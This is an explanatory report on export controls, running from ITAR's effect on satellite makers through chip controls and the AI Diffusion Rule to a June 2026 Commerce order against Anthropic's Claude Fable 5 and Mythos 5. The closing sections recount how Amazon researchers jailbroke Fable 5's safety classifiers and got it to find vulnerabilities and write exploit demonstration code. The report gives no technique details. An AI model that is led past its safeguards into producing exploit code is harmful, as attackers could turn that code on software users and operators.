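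The restrictions continued after delivery. A buyer that put any American part, however small, into its own satellite needed US permission to send that satellite to another country. The United States was the only country with such a rule. The European Space Agency (ESA) could not open American components to inspect them, which its head of quality called "the black-box theory" in an interview with SpaceNews. When an American valve malfunctioned in one European program, engineers asked for possible causes and received a list of the valve's performance figures, an ESA official told SpaceNews (2010). ESA was also planning a database of hardware failures in orbit and had begun talks with the Indian and Japanese space agencies about exchanging test data, but ITAR made it difficult for Americans to take part.

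The United States almost always approved exports of satellite parts to its allies, but they still had to put up with the delay and uncertainty of a license review. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and 4 percent with conditions. The remaining 0.3 percent were denied or returned for lack of information.

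### How European companies designed out American parts

Manufacturers first began designing out ITAR parts because of China. European governments allowed satellite sales to China, but US rules barred selling a satellite with any ITAR part to a Chinese company or launching it on a Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building communications satellites without ITAR parts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

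Alcatel already had a satellite platform, the Spacebus 4000, so it only needed suppliers who could replace particular components. Sodern sold a star tracker, the SED 16, whose processor and some other parts came from its usual American subcontractors. It also made the SED 26, which had the same design but no American components. The SED 26 flew on Apstar 6, a Hong Kong operator's satellite, which a Chinese rocket launched on April 12, 2005.

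The change then spread beyond China. Satellite makers order components in small numbers, so keeping two versions of one product is expensive. Sodern expected to drop the SED 16 and sell the SED 26 to everyone. Its American subcontractors would then lose their work on Western satellites too.

Public agencies paid for some of the harder replacements for American parts. ESA financed the development of European pressure regulators, latch valves and flow-control valves, although an official said buying American ones might cost half as much. ESA and the German space agency also funded a small communications satellite from the German company OHB that was meant to become ITAR-free eventually.

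Europe could not replace every American part. Around 2008, executives at two European manufacturers told SpaceNews that 50 to 60 percent of the electronic components in European satellites still came from outside Europe, mostly from the United States. The operator Eutelsat had to buy a 12-meter unfolding antenna from the American company Harris because no European company made one. Years earlier, ESA had asked European companies whether to develop such antennas, and they had replied that the market was too small for them to share the cost.

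### What investigators found in the "ITAR-free" satellites

Thales Alenia Space, which grew out of Alcatel's satellite business after two mergers, used the term "ITAR-free" for satellites with no parts on the State Department's munitions list. These satellites could still contain American parts that fell under the Commerce Department's rules, so the claim depended on suppliers classifying their parts correctly.

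In May 2008 the State Department asked its Paris embassy to check three satellites that Thales had built for Chinese and Hong Kong customers. The department's leaked cable, *Blue Lantern Post-Shipment End Use Check on Satellite Components* (2008), lists American parts licensed for the Spacebus 4000 program, including valves, sensors and thousands of transistors. Thales also built Spacebus 4000s for other customers, so the list did not prove that any of these parts were in the three satellites. When the embassy asked for parts lists, Thales declined, citing commercial secrecy and a French law against giving certain business information to foreign authorities (U.S. Embassy in Paris, *Thales Preliminary Response to Blue Lantern End Use Check on Satellite Components*, 2008).

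Better evidence came from Aeroflex, a New York electronics company, which disclosed in 2009 that it had shipped 100 custom chips to France for the Spacebus 4000 between 2001 and 2003 without the right license. According to the State Department, the chips later flew on rockets launched from China. In 2013 the department accused Aeroflex of 158 violations, many of them unrelated to Thales, and the company agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended (SpaceNews).

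Thales had argued for years that the State Department kept adding ordinary components to the munitions list to block sales to China. In August 2013 it abandoned that position and said that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000. The State Department agreed that the suppliers, not Thales, were responsible for any violations (SpaceNews). Thales had already given up its ITAR-free line by then, but it still needed American licenses for its other satellites, so it had a strong reason to settle the argument on the department's terms.

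### What the surveys and market data measured

The main source of figures is a 2007 Air Force study. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to 274 American space companies and business units, and 202 replied. The researchers combined the answers with industry revenue figures and federal launch records, and compared the US market share before and after the law changed.

| US share of world total | Before | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
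|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR licensing from 2003 to 2006, or $588 million a year. That was about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but, by Hoffner's estimate, 17 percent of its foreign sales. Complying with export controls cost the industry $49 million a year. Small suppliers spent 6 to 8 percent of their foreign sales on compliance, while the large prime contractors spent about 1 percent.

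The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) reported a larger survey. Of the 3,780 organizations that replied, 995 exported space products or services under the controls, and 35 percent of those had lost sales. Their estimated losses for 2009 to 2012 totaled between $988 million and $2 billion. One company called itself "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. Another found the rules so hard to interpret that it refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier, even though the supplier said the magnets were not controlled.

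The companies estimated these losses themselves, and they wanted looser rules. Neither survey collected the foreign customers' own reasons for buying elsewhere. But the 2007 figure leaves out contracts that American companies never bid on. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* estimated, from conversations with satellite executives, that these companies had avoided bidding on three to six contracts outside China since 1999. It also named buyers, including Telesat of Canada, that had chosen the European manufacturer Astrium at least partly because of ITAR.

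### Other reasons the American share fell

The telecommunications slump of the early 2000s is another possible explanation for the fall in the American share, and Hoffner considers it a key contributor. World revenue from satellite manufacturing barely fell, from an average of about $10.4 billion a year in 1996–98 to $10.2 billion in 2002–06, but the kind of satellite people bought changed. In the late 1990s American companies had built most of the satellites for large low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, both of which later went bankrupt. If low-orbit satellites are excluded, the American share of launches fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

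Timing explains some of the remaining 10 points. Manufacturers record revenue when a satellite is launched, typically two to three years after it is ordered. Six of the 10 points had been lost by 1999–2001, and many of the satellites launched in those years had been ordered before the law took effect.

European governments also invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, which introduced three new satellite platforms in the five years before the 2007 study, while American companies introduced none. When companies in that study were asked what made foreign products competitive, their most common write-in answer was "Buy European" policies or protectionism. These policies may have been partly a reaction to ITAR, so they are hard to count as a separate cause.

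By the end of the decade, ESA was replacing American components even though a strong euro made them cheap in Europe. But a weak euro would have helped European manufacturers earlier. It was worth less than a dollar for most of 2000 and 2001, when customers were ordering some of the satellites in the last column of the table.

Hoffner's strongest evidence is that the American share of manufacturing revenue was back near its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ITAR was driving the United States out of the business. It is weaker evidence about foreign customers, because the revenue series includes government satellites, and a large Pentagon order can raise the American share without any ally returning as a customer.

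The data don't show how much each cause contributed to the decline, but they suggest a rough limit on the export rules' share. Annual American satellite manufacturing revenue was about $2.4 billion lower in 2002–06 than in 1996–98. Even if the reported $588 million in lost sales had all been for satellites, it would explain only about a quarter of that fall. Counting contracts the companies didn't bid for would raise this share, and excluding sales they would have lost anyway would lower it.

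### The reform of 2013–14

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that many commercial satellites and their parts were not critical to national security, and that uncertainty about getting a license had encouraged other countries to develop ITAR-free alternatives. They asked Congress to give the President back the authority to remove satellites from the US Munitions List, and Congress did so in early 2013. The State Department published its revised list in May 2014, and the change for commercial satellites took effect that November.

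Communications satellites, less powerful imaging satellites and thousands of types of parts returned to Commerce Department control. Military and intelligence satellites stayed on the munitions list, along with 16 sensitive technologies. Many of the transferred items could now go to 36 allied and partner countries without an individual license. Commerce's usual 25 percent threshold for American content now applied to foreign satellites, so a European company could generally export one with a few American parts without asking Washington. Satellite exports to China remained barred, and a foreign satellite with even one American connector made specially for it still needed a license, which Washington would presumably refuse.

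The Chinese customers therefore did not come back, and in 2020 American satellite companies still could not do business in China. It is less clear whether allied buyers returned, because post-2014 sales figures that separate them from other customers are hard to find. ESA officials had warned in 2010 that their choices were becoming harder to reverse, since the new European production lines needed orders. In October 2024 Washington issued new rules to make space cooperation with allies easier. Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024) describes them as part of the first significant update since 2014.

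The first satellite sold as ITAR-free reached orbit six years after the law took effect. Alcatel could build and sell it because it already had a competitive satellite, a customer that could not buy an American one, and suppliers such as Sodern that could replace individual parts. But Europe was still developing its own valves after 11 years, and the Spacebus 4000 program had received controlled American chips throughout. If restrictions on AI models work the same way, an allied company that already builds competitive models should be selling a substitute by about 2032, six years after the June 2026 order, though the substitute should still depend on some American technology.

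## Chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2022 to 2025

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring licenses for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Because the United States acted alone, American equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research risked losing business to foreign competitors, as the satellite companies had. Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments' help to keep Chinese customers from turning to ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan.

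### What the Netherlands and Japan gained and gave up

The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish its text. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light. The Dutch had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Both governments acted under their own laws, and neither named China in its rule.

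In return for adopting their own controls on chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands and Japan mostly kept control over their companies' exports. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over two older models of ASML lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they contained any American parts. The Dutch extended their own rule to those machines in September 2024, after which ASML applied for export licenses from the Dutch government instead of the US government. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted both countries.

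Allies that adopted chip export controls gave up sales to China's most advanced factories and risked retaliation. Three days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The early commercial cost was modest, though. China still provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 because Chinese factories were buying up the older machines still available.

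This agreement was much closer to CoCom than to the pipeline sanctions, but it involved a handful of companies and a rival that all three governments worried about. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which put limits on allies themselves.

### Three groups of countries

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in Warsaw or Zurich could buy American AI chips without a license. Under the rule, BIS required a license for every destination but waived or eased the requirement depending on the country, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

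Eighteen allies and partners could receive unlimited chips: ten members of the European Union, including Germany and France, along with the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS would by default refuse licenses for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. All other countries had a quota. The news site Eunews counted more than 120 restricted countries.

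BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The table converts the rule's limits into H100s, using the text archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

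| What the limit covers in a capped country | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases without a license, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All licensed imports into the country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gives Washington security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company's chips in the country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
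| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A chip with twice the performance would use twice as much of the quota. The quota did not include chips that a country had imported before 2025 or chips belonging to approved companies, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The quota of 50,000 therefore limited buyers who lacked approval, and a capped country could end up with many more chips than that.

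### A data center in Poland and one in Germany

Suppose that a German company and a Polish company each want to build a data center at home with 100,000 H100s.

The German company buys all 100,000 chips after signing a one-time certificate. It promises not to pass the chips to anyone based outside the favored countries without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the largest AI models. If it later wants to sell some of the chips to a Polish firm, it needs BIS's permission.

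The Polish company can buy 1,700 chips a year without a license. It would need a license for the rest, and all licensed importers in Poland share a quota of 50,000 chips through 2027. Once they have used up the quota, BIS's policy is to refuse further applications. Assurances from the Polish government could raise the limit to 1.58 billion TPP, or 99,848 H100s, but the project would still slightly exceed it even if nobody else in Poland bought any chips.

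The Polish company's realistic option was to become a "validated end user", a company that BIS has approved in advance. It could then install its 100,000th chip in the last quarter of 2025. To qualify, it would have to show BIS a list of its customers, report on its chips twice a year, eliminate any dependence on advanced Chinese chips, and meet detailed American government security standards, which covered guard patrols and prohibited windows near the servers. Poland would also need an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the company's approval if either government withdrew from that arrangement.

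Ownership mattered as well as location. A German or American cloud company could apply for a broader approval that let it build in most of the world. The company could then put up to 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one capped country, and 25 percent in all of them together, without counting against those countries' quotas. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore install 70,000 of them in Poland. Poland might have had plenty of computing power, much of it foreign-owned. A Polish company building in Germany would have needed a license, though with a presumption that BIS would grant it.

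### Weights, open models and hosted access

BIS also created its first control on model weights, under classification number 4E091. It covered the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its top speed would take about 29 days to perform that many operations.

Sending controlled weights to any other country required a license, but BIS waived this requirement for companies headquartered in the favored countries if they kept the weights in a secure facility outside Macau and the embargoed countries. Companies from everywhere else faced a presumption of denial. The rule treated Germany and Poland more differently on weights than on chips, because Poland had a quota for chips but none for weights. A German company could keep controlled weights in a secure facility in Warsaw, while a Polish company most likely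 could not obtain them.

The rule also applied to model weights trained abroad on listed chips. So a French developer that had trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed an American license to send the weights to a Polish customer, even though both companies were in the European Union.

BIS did not control open weights. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, by setting the threshold at the amount of computation needed to match that model. Each stronger open release could therefore free some closed models from control. This avoided the main absurdity of the encryption rules, which required American companies to get permission to export products that foreigners could already download.

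The rule also let approved data centers give customers access to models through an API, and provided that BIS would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. A Polish company could therefore keep sending prompts to American models even if it was not allowed to hold copies of them. Foreign staff got a similar exemption, so a permanent employee of an American or allied AI company could work on the weights regardless of nationality. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position on both API access and foreign staff.

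### The case for the rule

The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), starts from assessments by US intelligence and homeland security agencies that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. Anyone who steals such a model's weights gets those abilities without the developer's safeguards, so the places that store weights have to be secure.

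The AI Diffusion Rule made security a condition of large chip purchases. Approved companies had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. If somebody could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a well-defined API. For a one-terabyte model, the restriction applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet line. The requirement seems sensible, and it's hard to see how Washington could have imposed it on foreign data centers without some control over the chips that went into them.

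The case for the rule also concerned where the industry would grow. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that data center builders are drawn to places with cheap power and generous subsidies, which may not be reliable partners or well insulated from Beijing. Quotas gave the governments of those places a reason to negotiate. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for work with foreign governments on "critical security and trust standards" and said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

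These two aims are in tension. Partners might want common rules for protecting model weights, but the US government wrote these rules, inspected compliance and could withdraw approval. BIS asked for public comments only after issuing the rule, and comments were due on May 15, the day companies had to start complying.

The country list also fit poorly with existing work on AI safety. In November 2024 the Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced models. Two of its members, Singapore and Kenya, were in the capped group. Their experts could test models alongside Americans but would presumably have had trouble getting permission to hold the weights of the largest ones.

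### The split in the European Union

Ten of the EU's 27 member states were on the favored list: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Cyprus's status was unclear. Mayer Brown counted it among the arms-embargoed countries, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* did not.

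BIS had chosen countries for their safeguards against diversion and their common interests with the United States. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported speculation that some governments had been left out because their leaders were friendly to Russia, or because goods might pass through their territory to countries outside the alliance. Friendliness to Russia might explain the exclusion of Hungary or Slovakia, but not that of the Baltic states or Poland, which spent a larger share of its economy on defense than any other NATO member.

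The European Commission responded the same day with the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two officials wrote that it was in America's own interest for the EU to buy chips without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to talking to the next one.

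The Baltic foreign ministers objected to "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and feared for their national AI industries (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*). Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected, and Swiss officials raised their country's exclusion with Washington. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that NATO allies were treated unequally and warned of tensions in the transatlantic partnership.

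The quota would not have been an immediate problem for most of these countries. Switzerland's new national supercomputer, Alps, had a little over 10,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 performance, about a fifth of one national quota. But the rule would have been a problem for what Europe wanted to build next. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that it would derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The EU had just picked seven sites for public AI computing centers, including one each in Greece and Luxembourg. In February 2025 the Commission announced "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so any of the 17 countries that wanted one would have had to go through the same approval process as the Polish company above.

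### Rescission without repeal

American companies also objected to the rule. Nvidia criticized it immediately, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that buyers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland would turn to other suppliers, which would benefit China. Both companies had sales at stake, but the new Trump administration was receptive to their objections.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS repeated the allies' complaint almost word for word, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It also promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" but did not name any.

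The AI Diffusion Rule legally remained in place because a press release can't repeal a regulation. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee in June that she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published. "It's really scary to me. Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). A final rule reached the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but BIS withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

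That May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

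### The American AI exports program

Meanwhile, the administration began trying to sell AI to the countries its predecessor had put under quotas. An executive order of July 23, 2025 created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers, and the government would help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Commerce was still working out the details in October, when it requested comments by November 28 (Federal Register, 2025).

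The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, also recommended that the United States press its allies to match American export controls and not to backfill, that is, not to sell China what American companies couldn't. It suggested using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies that refused. Allies could now buy as much as they liked, but the administration still expected them to follow American policy on sales to others.

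### What allies could infer

Between January and July 2025, Poland went from buying chips freely to facing a quota, and then to being a target customer for subsidized American exports. BIS dropped the quota before it took effect, so no Polish buyer lost a shipment to it. Optimists in Poland could conclude that American restrictions on allies don't last and that complaining and waiting works.

It would probably be too optimistic to expect allied complaints alone to overturn a future rule. Allies complained about the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but the Biden administration, which had written it, made no concessions. The rule was rescinded after a new president took office, and American companies had also lobbied for that result. An allied government can't count on a change of president or support from American companies next time.

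The favored countries also had reason to worry. Germany's unlimited access depended on one line in a regulation that BIS could amend without public comment, and a press release was enough to make that line irrelevant. Washington had to bargain with the Dutch and Japanese because their companies made machines that China needed and American companies could not fully replace. Poland and Switzerland had no such leverage over AI chips.

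The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, announced on May 13, 2025, wasted the efforts of allies that had taken its security standards seriously. A company that had begun rebuilding a data center to American specifications could no longer get the approval it was working toward, and a government preparing to offer assurances in return for a doubled quota no longer had a quota to negotiate.

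## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, thirteen months after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department restricted hosted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted hosted access. Both models were successors to one that allied banks and governments had spent the spring asking for.

### Who could use Mythos Preview that spring

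Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organizations could use it through Project Glasswing to repair flaws in their own code before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the 12 launch partners were all American technology or financial companies. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. By early June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 each, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

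Large American banks got early access to Mythos, but European banks did not. On April 21, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have the model "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that access was expected soon, citing sources. But European banks were still locked out on May 19, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Anthropic had instead agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators.

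EU officials wanted to test the model because they feared it could expose weaknesses across Europe's banking system. The European Parliament scheduled a session on May 6 with the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice, which the Dutch lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying" (Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*).

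Japan's three largest banks took their request for access to Mythos to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on May 12, and the American side signaled that it would look favorably on the request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A day later, a source told Reuters that the banks would soon have access (*Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). So a month before the order, allied companies already treated access to Mythos as partly the US government's decision.

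On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos. The next day Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India (TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, so some may not have started using the model before the order.

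The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked. The dispute damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released its next models.

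### The executive order of June 2

President Trump started his term by removing federal oversight of AI. By early May 2026, his staff were considering a formal government role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Later that month, the White House abruptly postponed a draft order nearly identical to the one Trump signed on June 2 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

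The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework for the developers of those models. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", the organizations that get it early, and would choose those partners together with the government. The order doesn't define who can be a trusted partner or mention allied governments.

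The section on new models cannot be used to require a license for releasing or distributing them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had secured that limit, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

### Three days of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like harmful hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had helped the company attack these safeguards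 for thousands of hours in total before the launch. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the administration of the release date several times and that nobody objected.

Amazon's researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials during a June 11 call about something else, and then with Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

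The two sides describe June 12 differently. An administration official said officials talked to Anthropic for hours early that day and could not persuade it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

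Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in News Times, 2026). The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

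The law firm guide *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) calls the order a cease-and-desist directive. Formally, it was a license requirement, and Anthropic could apply through BIS's online portal for permission to serve a particular foreign customer. Permission for individual customers was little help with a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

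### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by June 16. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with a dozen questions about the order. Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick could change it "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

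A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day.

| Dates (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The public | Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From July 1 | The public | The approved US institutions, and other partners as Anthropic arranged with the government |

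The June 26 letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days a French engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for the safer Fable 5.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks gave the government's side that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The administration, he said, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control when Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security systems.

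Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, foreigners barred from using Fable 5 could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models, and some of it from a Chinese model.

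Anthropic had a financial interest in playing the finding down, since it had filed for a stock market listing and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Its first statement mentioned only the vulnerabilities, and the exploit code came up 18 days later. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

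The comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Officials could reasonably worry that a more persistent attacker would use a similar technique to unlock abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic says that this technique exposed none of those abilities and that, as of June 30, nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. It also concedes that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. On June 30 the government agreed to let the model back without requiring full resistance, a condition that would probably have kept it out permanently.

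It accepted a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. The figure is the company's own and applies only to that technique. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

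CAISI's favorable view of the old safeguards is awkward for the department. At a House hearing in July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, denied that the order "was based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). CAISI may have formed its favorable view only after June 12, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. But the government has not published any evaluation that supports the order, so outsiders can only weigh Anthropic's tests against officials' descriptions.

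### Pressure on a disfavored company?

Some observers thought the order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who now criticizes the administration's treatment of the company, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or the result of extreme hawkishness, and called it "simply cartoonish" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

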